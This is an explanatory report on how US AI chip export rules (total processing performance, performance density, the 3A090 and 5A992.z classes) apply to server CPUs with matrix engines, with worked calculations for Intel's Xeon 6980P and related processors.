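# Server CPUs with Matrix Engines Under the US AI Chip Export Thresholds

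## US chip export rules and matrix engines in server processors

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. It identifies these chips by a score calculated from their peak speed at multiplying and adding numbers. If a chip's score is high enough (for some chips, high enough for the chip's size), the exporter must get a government licence or notify the government before exporting it to a Chinese buyer. Regulators wrote the scoring formula with graphics processing units (GPUs) and other AI accelerators in mind. Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a server's operating system and most of its other software, used to score far below the threshold. Some no longer do, because Intel and other vendors now build matrix engines into them, which are circuits that do neural network arithmetic much faster than the rest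 of the CPU can.

Intel lists its Xeon 6980P, a server CPU with 128 cores, under 5A992.c, the export class for mass-market products that contain encryption. Most commercial buyers in China can receive products in that class without a licence. However, applying the AI chip formula to the matrix engines in all 128 cores gives a score in either the lower or the stricter of two controlled tiers, depending on the clock speed used. It is also open to dispute whether the rules cover CPUs at all, since the entry for AI chips does not name them.

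### The control list and its codes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act authorises a list of controlled items, licence requirements for exporting them, and a ban on unauthorised exports. The rules also cover reexports, meaning shipments of the same goods from one foreign country to another.

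Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the code for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Paragraph .a of that entry is the stricter tier and paragraph .b the lower one. A company can usually classify its own product or ask BIS for a ruling, so the code on a vendor's website may be only the vendor's own reading of the rules.

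Server CPUs fall under the list's encryption category because they contain hardware for encrypting data. Mass-market products in that category get lighter treatment under 5A992.c. Powerful AI chips could have qualified for the same treatment, since most of them contain encryption too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first dealt with this overlap through a catch-all phrase covering items "identified elsewhere" on the list that met the AI chip parameters, but exporters complained that they could not work with it. In October 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with new .z paragraphs in nine existing entries (BIS, 2023). One of them, 5A992.z, covers products that fit 5A992.c and also meet the parameters of 3A090 or of 4A090, the matching entry for computers and assemblies. The practical question for a processor like the 6980P is therefore whether it falls under 5A992.c or 5A992.z.

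### What the classification means for a sale to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls 5A992.c products only for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS (2022) listed only Iran, Syria and North Korea as countries where such controls required a licence, so the classification itself does not block sales to China. A seller must still check the buyer and the intended use, because BIS has separate rules on blacklisted companies and military customers.

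A 3A090 or 5A992.z product needs a licence for China unless an exception applies. The most important exception for server CPUs is Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which BIS created in the 2023 rule. Among chips that vendors design or market for data centres, only the lower tier is eligible. The exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the transaction, after which the exporter receives either a confirmation number or notice that it cannot use the exception. NAC never covers a military buyer or a military use.

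| Where the formula puts a data-centre chip | Class if it is a mass-market product with encryption | What a sale to a commercial buyer in China needs |
|---|---|---|
| Below both tiers | 5A992.c | No licence on account of the class |
| Lower tier (3A090.b) | 5A992.z | Notice to BIS under NAC, or a licence |
| Stricter tier (3A090.a) | 5A992.z | A licence |

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed licence applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which the law firm Fenwick said made it "almost certain that a license application would be denied". BIS then moved some chips to case-by-case review, which gives applications a real chance. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on the formula and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 accelerator meets these limits, and the 6980P is well below both. The exporter must also certify,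 among other things, that US customers will not face delays, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of shipments to US customers, and that an independent US laboratory will test the goods. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so reexports from places such as a warehouse in Asia still face the presumption of denial.

The class has also begun to matter for sales outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined score of 12,000,000 and lists 5A992.z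 among the classes covered. The new control therefore applies to server CPUs in 5A992.z but not to those in 5A992.c. The same rule adds a licence requirement for sales of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes US-headquartered customers. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The rescinded parts include several licence exceptions, but NAC predates that scheme.

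### Cores, clocks and dies

A core is a complete processor that fetches instructions from memory, carries them out and stores the results. The 128 cores of the 6980P can run 128 different programs at once or split one large program between them.

A clock signal keeps the circuits of a core in step. Its speed is measured in gigahertz, or billions of ticks per second, and a core's peak arithmetic rate is that speed multiplied by the number of operations the core can complete per tick. A modern CPU's clock speed varies, rising when the chip has power and cooling to spare and falling under heavy load. Vendors list a base clock, which they specify for sustained work at rated power, and one or more higher "turbo" speeds, including the highest speed with every core active. An exporter of AI accelerators can usually find the peak number of operations per second on the data sheet. CPU data sheets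 rarely give this figure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so someone has to choose a clock speed and calculate it.

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a larger wafer. Customers buy it in a package, which houses the die and has contacts that connect it to the rest of the computer. Lithography machines cannot print a die beyond a certain size, and large dies are more likely to contain defects, so vendors now build their largest processors from several dies side by side in one package. The 6980P has five dies, of which three carry the cores and two handle connections to the outside. The export rules depend partly on a chip's computing power per square millimetre, so the figure for the 6980P depends on which dies count toward the area.

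### Vector units, matrix engines and GPUs

The simplest arithmetic instruction in a core works on one pair of numbers. A vector unit applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Intel's AVX-512 works on rows 512 bits wide, enough for sixteen 32-bit numbers or sixty-four 8-bit ones. Server CPUs had vector units long before people thought of them as AI hardware, and programmers use them for video, compression, scientific simulation and many other tasks.

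Neural networks spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which multiplies one grid of numbers by another. Multiplying two 16-by-16 grids produces 256 entries, each the sum of 16 products. Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total is called a multiply-accumulate (MAC), so the whole calculation takes 4,096 MACs. A vector unit that performs 16 MACs per instruction needs 256 instructions and must repeatedly supply the same numbers to its arithmetic circuits. A matrix engine can hold both grids close to its multipliers, reuse each number many times, and finish the calculation with a single instruction that takes several clock cycles.

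Intel's matrix engine is called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Every performance core in its recent Xeons has an AMX unit, but the smaller "efficiency" cores used in some Xeons do not. Arm, a British company that licenses its designs to many other chip makers, has the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), in which one unit may serve a single core or several.

GPUs do the same arithmetic on a far larger scale, but a data-centre GPU is normally a separate processor with its own memory. A program on the CPU has to send it the data, start the work and collect the results. In a typical AI server, according to CSET, one CPU coordinates four or more AI chips this way. The traffic between them can become a bottleneck, and the delay is most noticeable when running a trained model (inference), because a user is waiting for the answer. Code that hands work to an accelerator is also harder to write than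 code that stays on the CPU. A matrix engine inside the CPU core avoids both problems because it works from the server's main memory and a program calls it with an ordinary instruction.

CSET also attributes the spread of matrix hardware in CPUs to a GPU shortage that pushed some cloud companies to look for substitutes. Alibaba Cloud advertised fifth-generation Xeons as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models, and the South Korean company Naver moved certain AI applications from Nvidia GPUs to Xeons. Xeons are still not equal to GPUs, since very few CPUs have the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators depend on. As far as CSET's researchers knew, customers were using CPUs mainly for inference, not for training new models. This use is still of some interest to export regulators because a Chinese company that moves its inference to CPUs frees its scarce accelerators for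 training.

A vendor can also sell the CPU without the matrix engine. Intel disabled a vector extension on its 2021 Alder Lake desktop chips, first in microcode (the low-level instructions built into the processor) and later in the silicon. CSET expected US companies to disable matrix extensions on chips for the Chinese market if BIS kept CPUs under export controls.

### How the test changed between 2022 and 2023

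When BIS created 3A090 in October 2022, the control applied only to chips that had an arithmetic score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The link test made sense for training large AI models, which companies spread over thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to one another. It also made the control easy for vendors to avoid. After the rule took effect, GPU designers disabled some of the links or computing cores and sold the reduced versions, including Nvidia's A800 and H800, in China.

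A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips the 2022 rule did not control could train AI models nearly as well as chips it did. BIS rewrote the entry, replacing the interconnect bandwidth parameter with performance density, which is the score divided by the area of silicon, so that buyers could not get around the control by ordering more, smaller chips. It also added the lower tier, which starts well below a score of 4,800 for chips that are dense enough. Chips scoring below 4,800 are exempt if vendors neither design nor market them for data centres, so the exemption covers desktop processors but not Xeons.

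From then on, a chip could fall under the control because of its arithmetic performance alone, however slow its links. It is doubtful that the earlier link test had kept the largest server CPUs out. Its 600 GB/s threshold counted traffic in both directions over every connection except those to volatile memory, the ordinary working memory of a computer. The total therefore included connections to network cards, storage, GPUs and a second CPU. PCI Express 5.0, the usual standard for most of these, carries about 8 GB/s per lane in both directions combined, so about 75 lanes are enough to reach the threshold, and the 6980P has 96.

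The new lower tier probably did more to bring CPUs under the export rules. When CSET applied the 2023 thresholds to CPUs, it found 13 Xeon data-centre models that appeared to be eligible for NAC, which for a data-centre chip means the lower tier. Measured the same way, all 13 would have fallen short of the 4,800 that the 2022 rule required, so that rule would not have covered them whatever their interconnect bandwidth.

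## How the rules measure a chip: total processing performance and performance density

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) determines whether it falls under 3A090. A technical note to 3A090 defines both TPP and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, contains the full text of the note.

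Judging by their listed changes, later rules have not altered the definitions. In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted the entry in a correction that kept the same thresholds and changed only the table of licence requirements. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved a deadline for chip designers. The January 2026 BIS rule on licence reviews still referred to the same technical note for the meaning of TPP. The November 2026 rule on remote access amends the part of the regulations that contains the control list, but neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's mentions a new formula or new thresholds. The 2025 definitions therefore very probably still apply in December 2026.

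### The TPP formula

For each processing unit on the chip, the exporter calculates:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The chip's TPP is the sum of these values over all its processing units.

MacTOPS is the unit's peak rate of multiply-accumulates (MACs), in trillions per second. Each MAC has the form D = A × B + C. The formula for total processing performance includes a 2 because chip makers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Data sheets already follow this convention, so a figure in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or TFLOPS (the same for floating-point numbers) normally equals 2 × MacTOPS and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

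The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication, A or B, regardless of the size of the running total. Matrix engines usually add products of 8-bit numbers into a 32-bit total so that the sum does not overflow. Such an operation has a bit length of 8, and an exporter who used 32 by mistake would get four times the correct score. If a program multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one, the bit length is also 8.

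Most AI chips can work in several number formats, and only the highest TPP among them counts. The 8-bit and 16-bit figures are usually the same. A row of fixed width holds twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, and designers normally provide enough arithmetic circuits to process a full row in either format. Halving the bit length therefore doubles the number of operations, which leaves TPP unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. A vector unit that can perform a full row of MACs in every format would have the same TPP at 32 and 64 bits too.

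Some chips perform 8-bit operations no faster than 16-bit ones. Their 16-bit TPP is twice their 8-bit TPP, and the exporter must use the 16-bit figure. A vendor cannot lower a chip's TPP by advertising only the 8-bit rate, because the test depends on the formats the chip is designed for.

Exporters also have to calculate TPP from the chip's rate on dense matrices, where it performs every multiplication. Some accelerators can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and vendors often advertise this "sparse" rate, which is commonly double the dense one.

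### Theoretical peak and published claims

An exporter must calculate MacTOPS "at its maximum value theoretically possible". Real programs run more slowly, partly because the arithmetic circuits wait for data from memory, but benchmark results do not affect the score. A CPU with ordinary server memory has the same TPP as an accelerator with the same peak arithmetic rate and several times the memory bandwidth, even though the accelerator would run large AI models much faster.

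If a chip has a published rate, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumes that the maximum is the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure". This is apparently a misprint for "a manual or brochure", a phrase that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) used in an earlier rule on computers. The published rate is enough for most GPUs, but CPUs usually don't have one, and the note gives no guidance on which clock speed to use for them.

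It is also unclear what an exporter should do if the manufacturer claims a lower rate than the hardware could theoretically reach. The word "assumed" suggests that better evidence could override the manufacturer's claim, but an exporter who relies on the published figure is following the text as written. The question matters more for CPUs than for GPUs because a CPU vendor that publishes a figure may have measured it on a particular program or at a particular clock speed.

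Under the January 2026 rule, companies that want case-by-case review must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the chip's "peak power consumption at max TPP". This suggests that BIS has in mind a maximum TPP at which the chip can actually run, at least briefly, since the power figure would make little sense otherwise. However, BIS wrote the requirement for accelerators such as the H200, so it is weak evidence about how to treat a CPU.

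TPP is hard for anyone except the designer to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in January 2025 that a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, may find it difficult to work out a chip's performance from its design file. Some contracts forbid the foundry from analysing the file. BIS therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip they export is a 3A090.a chip designed for data centres.

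They can overcome the presumption with a data sheet or statement from an approved or authorised designer that gives the TPP and performance density. Under certain conditions, they can instead show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. To estimate the count, they multiply the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. The presumption does not apply to other exporters, such as a vendor selling its finished processors. But if an outside foundry makes a processor with too many transistors to pass that test, the foundry's compliance depends on the designer's TPP calculation.

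### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area, which is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current rises above the surface of the silicon, often as a thin fin, instead of lying flat. This gives better control of the current and lets manufacturers make the transistor smaller. Leading manufacturers switched to this design during the 2010s, so the dies that contain the cores of current server processors all count. Memory dies and logic dies made on older planar processes do not count.

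The whole area of a qualifying die counts, including the parts that do no matrix arithmetic. This favours CPUs, because much of a server processor consists of cache memory, circuits that fetch and schedule instructions, and connections to memory and other devices. These parts add area but no TPP, so they lower the performance density. An accelerator uses more of its silicon for multipliers and typically has a much higher density.

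### The four tests

A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it passes any one of these tests:

| Paragraph | Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | Lower | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

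The last test has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip that scores above 4,800 may pass both it and the first test. This makes no practical difference because the chip is already in the stricter tier.

The density thresholds are easier to apply to CPUs after converting them into areas. A chip has a density of at least 3.2 if its area is no more than its TPP divided by 3.2. At a TPP of 1,600, that is 500 mm². The same calculation for the other thresholds gives the following limits, rounded to the nearest square millimetre:

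| TPP | Stricter tier if the area is at most | Otherwise, lower tier if the area is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 270 mm² | 500 mm² |
| 2,000 | 338 mm² | 625 mm² |
| Just under 2,400 | 405 mm² | 750 mm² |
| 2,400 | 405 mm² | 1,500 mm² |
| 3,600 | 608 mm² | 2,250 mm² |
| Just under 4,800 | 811 mm² | 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | Any area | Does not arise |

The area limit for the lower tier doubles from 750 to 1,500 mm² at a TPP of 2,400, because the minimum density drops from 3.2 to 1.6. A chip with more than 750 mm² of applicable area therefore cannot fall under 3A090 at any TPP below 2,400. The largest server processors exceed that area, so crossing a TPP of 1,600 has no effect on them. The thresholds that matter for them are 2,400 for the lower tier and 4,800 for the stricter one.

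A chip with between 1,500 and 3,000 mm² of applicable silicon enters the lower tier only when its TPP reaches 1.6 times that area, so a TPP of 2,400 is not enough. A processor with 2,000 mm², for example, needs a TPP of 3,200. Above 3,000 mm², no chip falls in the lower tier, and a chip goes directly from no control under 3A090 to the stricter tier at a TPP of 4,800.

Area matters only when TPP is below 4,800. Near the boundary of this lower tier, enlarging a chip can also remove it from control. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 1,800 mm² has a density of 1.67 and is controlled. If a larger cache increased the area to 1,900 mm², the density would drop to 1.58 and the chip would no longer be controlled, even though it would probably be slightly better at running AI models. Extra silicon is expensive, so a vendor seems unlikely to add it just for this purpose. But the example shows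 why a disagreement about which dies to count can change a processor's classification.

### A worked example

A hypothetical data-centre processor has 80 cores, each with a matrix engine, and runs at 2.5 GHz. Each engine can complete 1,000 8-bit MACs or 500 16-bit MACs per clock cycle, and it adds the products into 32-bit totals. The package contains two 600 mm² core dies made on a non-planar process and one 300 mm² I/O die made on an older planar process.

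| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit MAC rate | 80 × 1,000 × 2.5 billion per second | 200 MacTOPS |
| Operations per second | 2 × 200 | 400 TOPS |
| TPP at 8 bits | 400 × 8 | 3,200 |
| TPP at 16 bits | 2 × 100 × 16 | 3,200 |
| Applicable die area | 600 + 600 | 1,200 mm² |
| Performance density | 3,200 ÷ 1,200 | 2.67 |

The TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and the density is between 1.6 and 5.92, so the processor belongs to the lower tier under 3A090.b.1. (This assumes that the entry covers CPUs.)

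The result is fairly insensitive to the area. If the vendor had made the connection die on a non-planar process, the area would be 1,500 mm² and the density 2.13, which is still in the lower tier. The processor would leave that tier only if the area exceeded 2,000 mm².

Clock speed has a larger effect. At 3.75 GHz the TPP would reach 4,800, and the processor would move to the stricter tier whatever its area. Below 1.875 GHz the TPP would be less than 2,400, and 3A090 would not cover the chip. The vendor could also avoid coverage at 2.5 GHz by disabling cores. A chip with 60 cores has a TPP of 2,400, which is still enough for the lower tier, but with 59 cores the TPP falls to 2,360, and the density of 1.97 is too low for the tests that begin at a TPP of 1,600.

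Now suppose each core also has a 512-bit vector unit, which can perform 64 8-bit MACs per clock cycle. Across 80 cores, these units have a TPP of about 205. If the exporter adds this to the score for the matrix engines, the total is about 3,405. This processor stays in the same tier, but the extra 6% could put one that is just below a threshold over it.

Whether to add the two scores depends on what counts as a processing unit, which the note doesn't define. If the vector unit and the matrix engine are separate units, a literal reading says to add them. But a core may not be able to run both at full speed at once, in which case the sum would exceed the chip's theoretical maximum. Under an older US formula for computers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security printed it in 2006, exporters counted only units that could run simultaneously and chose the combination with the highest total. The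 TPP note has no equivalent instruction, though "theoretically possible" arguably leads to the same answer.

### The older measure for computers

US export rules also contain a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which treats matrix engines very differently. BIS introduced it in 2006 to implement an agreement among the 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. APP applies to whole computers and counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with 64 bits or more. Scientific simulations, such as those used in weapons research, often need this precision.

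The exporter first calculates a rate R for each processor by multiplying the number of 64-bit operations per tick by the clock frequency. The next step is to multiply each rate by a weight W and add up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), or one trillion weighted operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for any other processor. A vector processor here means an old type of supercomputer chip with at least eight registers that each hold 64 or more 64-bit numbers. Vector units alone do not qualify modern server cores, since a 512-bit register holds only eight such numbers.

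In the invented processor, each vector unit can perform eight 64-bit MACs per tick, which count as 16 operations. At 2.5 GHz, 80 cores reach 3.2 trillion operations per second, and the weight of 0.3 reduces this to an APP of 0.96 WT. The matrix engines add nothing because they cannot do 64-bit arithmetic. Removing them would leave the APP unchanged but cut the TPP from about 3,405 to about 205. An engine that could multiply 64-bit floating-point numbers would count toward both measures.

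The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately left short numbers out of APP. The formula that APP replaced, Composite Theoretical Performance, counted them. By 2006 even cheap processors had multimedia instructions that worked on rows of short numbers, and BIS said that including these instructions overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. Neural networks have since made fast arithmetic on short numbers valuable in its own right, and TPP counts it in full.

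BIS also meant the weights in APP to account for the gap between peak and useful speed. It chose 0.3 for ordinary processors as a rough estimate of how they performed relative to vector machines on a range of applications. TPP has no such adjustment, so a trillion 8-bit operations per second count the same in a CPU as in a GPU. Performance density partly compensates for this, because much of the silicon in CPUs does other work, which lowers their density, but density makes no difference once a CPU's TPP reaches 4,800.

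## Peak matrix rate of a Xeon with AMX, and which clock speed to use

Intel does not appear to publish a peak rate in operations per second for the 6980P, so anyone who wants its TPP has to calculate it. CSET did this for most of the CPUs it examined by multiplying the operations a core can perform per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The first two numbers are fairly easy to establish for the 6980P, but the clock speed is harder because Intel lists three. The TPP is below 4,800 at the lowest speed and far above it at the other two.

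### The rate of one core

AMX gives each core eight registers called tiles and a unit that multiplies one tile by another. A tile holds up to 16 rows of 64 bytes. Each row can hold 64 numbers in INT8 (8-bit integers) or 32 in BF16 (a 16-bit floating-point format). According to Intel (2022), BF16 is accurate enough for most training, while INT8 suits inference that works with less precision.

A single AMX instruction multiplies two full tiles and adds the products to a third tile, which holds a 16-by-16 grid of 32-bit totals. In BF16, each total receives 32 products, so the instruction performs 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 MACs. Intel (2023) lists a throughput of 16 cycles for these instructions in an update to its optimisation manual, meaning a core can start a new one every 16 cycles.

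| | BF16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Products added to each total | 32 | 64 |
| MACs per instruction | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Cycles per instruction | 16 | 16 |
| Operations per cycle (two per MAC) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Operations per cycle × bit length | 16,384 | 16,384 |

Both formats therefore give the same TPP. At 1 GHz, one core contributes 16.384 to the chip's TPP, and for a whole processor:

TPP = cores × clock speed in GHz × 16.384

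The manual also lists a latency of 52 cycles, which is how long a core takes to finish one multiplication. This doesn't reduce the peak rate if the program always has at least four independent multiplications in progress. Loading data need not reduce it either, because a core can load and multiply at the same time. A core can load one tile every 8 cycles, so loading two new tiles for each multiplication would take 16 cycles, which is all the time between the start of one multiplication and the next. Intel's sample code halves the loading time by using each tile twice, so four multiplications need only four loads, or 32 cycles of loading for 64 cycles of arithmetic. If the data is in the core's nearest cache, a well-written program should therefore be able to come close to 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle.

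Intel's *借助英特尔® 高级矩阵扩展（英特尔® AMX）加速人工智能 (AI) 工作负载* (2023), a Chinese-language sales brochure about speeding up AI with AMX, gives the same rates for fourth-generation Xeons: 2,048 INT8 or 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used AI software framework, repeats these numbers. Omori (2025), in *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*, calculates 1,024 from the 16-cycle throughput. PyTorch cites the brochure and Omori relies on the manual, so neither is independent confirmation, but the two Intel documents agree despite being written for different readers.

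A bigger uncertainty is that both documents describe fourth-generation Xeons, while the 6980P belongs to the later Xeon 6 family. Intel's slides on Xeon 6 add a third AMX format, FP16, which is also 16 bits wide and so gives the same TPP as BF16 if it runs at the same speed. Omori's table lists FP16's throughput as "16?", with a question mark because Intel had not listed a figure. The calculations below assume that Xeon 6 cores keep the 16-cycle throughput in every format. If Intel had doubled the unit's speed, the 6980P would have a TPP of about 8,389 at its base clock, and the choice of clock speed would no longer affect its tier.

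The peak rate depends on the number of cores, not threads, because two threads on one core share its AMX unit. Intel warns that running AMX code on both threads may reduce performance. Each core of the 6980P can run two threads, so an operating system may report 256 processors for its 128 cores.

### TPP of the 6980P at each clock speed

The 128-core 6980P gains about 2,097 TPP per GHz. *CPU Information*, a table of Xeon 6900 processors from the server maker Supermicro, lists the 6980P with a base clock of 2.0 GHz, an all-core turbo of 3.2 GHz and a maximum turbo of 3.9 GHz. 矢澤 (2025), a manager at Intel's Japanese subsidiary, gives the same speeds in the presentation *Bringing AI everywhere in HPC*.

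| Clock speed | GHz | INT8 rate (TOPS) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base clock | 2.0 | 524 | 4,194 |
| Speed at which TPP reaches 4,800 | 2.29 | 600 | 4,800 |
| All-core turbo | 3.2 | 839 | 6,711 |
| Maximum turbo, applied to every core | 3.9 | 1,022 | 8,179 |

If 3A090 covers CPUs, the 6980P is in the stricter tier at any clock speed above about 2.29 GHz, only 14% above its base clock. At the base clock, it could be only in the lower tier, and whether it is depends on its die area. Its TPP drops below 2,400 only at clock speeds under 1.14 GHz, so none of the listed speeds puts the chip below both of the TPP thresholds that matter for large processors.

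The other four processors in the 6900P series are less powerful, but the clock speed matters for most of them too:

| Processor | Cores | TPP at base clock | TPP at all-core turbo | TPP reaches 4,800 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6980P | 128 | 4,194 (2.0 GHz) | 6,711 (3.2 GHz) | 2.29 GHz |
| 6979P | 120 | 4,129 (2.1 GHz) | 6,291 (3.2 GHz) | 2.44 GHz |
| 6972P | 96 | 3,775 (2.4 GHz) | 5,505 (3.5 GHz) | 3.05 GHz |
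| 6952P | 96 | 3,303 (2.1 GHz) | 5,033 (3.2 GHz) | 3.05 GHz |
| 6960P | 72 | 3,185 (2.7 GHz) | 4,483 (3.8 GHz) | 4.07 GHz |

All five are below 4,800 at the base clock, and all but the 6960P are above it at the all-core turbo. The 6960P would need 4.07 GHz to reach 4,800, above its maximum turbo of 3.9 GHz.

### Which speed fits the rule

The rule asks for the theoretical maximum without naming a clock speed.

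An exporter who wanted to use the base clock could argue that it is the only speed Intel specifies for sustained work at the chip's rated power (500 watts for the 6980P). The base clock is also easy to find, since nearly every server CPU has a published one.

But the rule doesn't require the chip to sustain its maximum. It is hard to see how 2.0 GHz could be the maximum when Intel lists 3.2 GHz for all cores together. The base clock also depends heavily on the power rating that the vendor chooses. The 6972P and 6952P have the same number of cores and the same maximum turbo, but Intel rates the first at 500 watts and the second at 400. Their base clocks are 2.4 and 2.1 GHz, so the 6972P has a TPP 14% higher on this reading. A vendor could therefore lower a chip's TPP by giving it a lower power rating and base clock while leaving the turbo speeds mostly alone. (The all-core turbo isn't immune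 to such choices either. It differs by 9% between these two chips.)

A literal reading of TPP supports using the maximum turbo clock. TPP is a sum over processing units, and any one core of the 6980P can run at 3.9 GHz, so adding the maximums for all 128 cores gives 8,179. But the cores can't all run at 3.9 GHz at once within Intel's limits, so the chip could never reach this total. BIS's request for power consumption "at max TPP" weakly points the same way.

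This leaves the all-core turbo as the best of the three listed speeds. CSET also uses it where vendors list one, and otherwise uses the base clock. It acknowledges that owners can overclock CPUs beyond the all-core turbo, but uses only advertised speeds. Its method gives the 6980P a TPP of 6,711, well into the stricter tier. One weakness is that a chip's TPP depends on what the vendor chooses to publish. If Intel had not listed an all-core turbo for the 6980P, the method would give 4,194.

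### The lower speed limit for AMX code

The all-core turbo may still be too high, because a Xeon limits its clock speed according to the instructions it is running. Heavy arithmetic draws more power, so the processor has a lower maximum speed for AVX-512 code than for ordinary code. Intel calls these levels frequency licences, which are unrelated to export licences. AMX has its own licence, usually with a lower maximum speed than AVX-512.

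The 3.2 GHz all-core turbo is probably the limit for ordinary code. If so, the 6980P cannot run all its AMX units at full rate at that speed, and a TPP of 6,711 is above the chip's theoretical maximum. The correct speed would then be the highest at which every core can run AMX code continuously.

It seems reasonable for a theoretical maximum to account for the frequency limit, a practical limit tied to power, even though it ignores I/O and memory delays. Those delays depend on the program, and a program that works only on data already in the core avoids most of them. The frequency limit is a property of the processor, and no program can get around it while using AMX heavily.

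The processor may exceed the AMX speed limit when a program keeps the AMX units busy less than 15% of the time. This can't raise the peak matrix rate, because even at 3.2 GHz, units that work 15% of the time perform only about as many operations as a chip with a TPP of 1,007.

Neither Supermicro's table nor 矢澤's presentation includes the AMX limit for the 6980P. The limit would have to be below 2.29 GHz, more than 28% lower than the ordinary all-core turbo, to keep the TPP under 4,800. That is a large reduction, but the manual gives no speeds in GHz that would rule it out. On this reading, the stricter tier therefore looks more likely than the lower one. Intel presumably knows the limit, and other exporters could ask Intel or run AMX code on every core of a 6980P and record the clock speed.

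CSET asked BIS to provide a standard method for calculating the TPP of CPUs, citing the choice between base and boost clock as an example of the subjective decisions companies now have to make. It also pointed out that clear guidance would help foundries such as TSMC and Samsung screen orders from Chinese chip designers. A designer who wanted to hide a controlled CPU would have a reason to quote TPP at a low base clock, and a foundry could not easily show that this was wrong.

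### Whether Intel has made a claim of its own

A published peak rate would make much of this calculation unnecessary, because BIS assumes the highest rate a manufacturer claims is the maximum. CSET found TOPS figures for a few processors, including Nvidia's Grace CPU Superchip and Tachyum's Prodigy series, and used them directly.

Intel tends to describe the AI performance of Xeons in other ways, such as by comparing them with competing products. In 矢澤's presentation, a server with two 6980Ps runs ResNet-50, an image recognition model, 5.5 times as fast as one with two of AMD's 96-core EPYC 9654 processors. Converting that ratio into operations per second would require knowing the AMD server's rate, and the result would be a measured speed rather than a peak.

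The other is the rate per cycle in Intel's Chinese brochure. This comes closer to a claim, since a reader only has to multiply 2,048 operations by the number of cores and a clock speed. An official applying the rule strictly could say that Intel has published all the necessary numbers and that the highest result counts. But the brochure covers an earlier generation of Xeons, and it doesn't specify which clock speed to use, which is the main question.

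If Intel published a TOPS figure for the 6980P, one calculated at turbo speed would look better in marketing, but it would also be strong evidence that the chip belongs in the stricter tier.

### Adding the AVX-512 units

Each core also has AVX-512 vector units that can perform MACs. According to CSET, nearly all third-, fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons have two such units per core, except the low-end "Bronze" models. Each unit processes 512 bits of input per cycle. Counting each MAC as two operations, one unit adds 1,024 to the product of the core's operations per cycle and bit length, and two units add 2,048. Intel's figure of 256 INT8 operations per cycle for third-generation Xeons, which had no AMX, gives the same result (256 × 8 = 2,048).

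BIS has not defined a processing unit, so the practical question is whether a core can run its vector units and its AMX unit at full speed together. Intel's manual suggests that a core can run one of its two vector units at full speed alongside AMX, but usually not both.

A core sends instructions to its arithmetic circuits through several ports. The AMX unit shares port five with one of the two 512-bit vector units. Intel says that the processor usually closes this port to vector instructions during AMX work to save power, even though an AMX multiplication on full tiles occupies it for only one cycle in 16. Reopening the port stalls the core for a few cycles, and frequent switching can slow a program by up to 20%.

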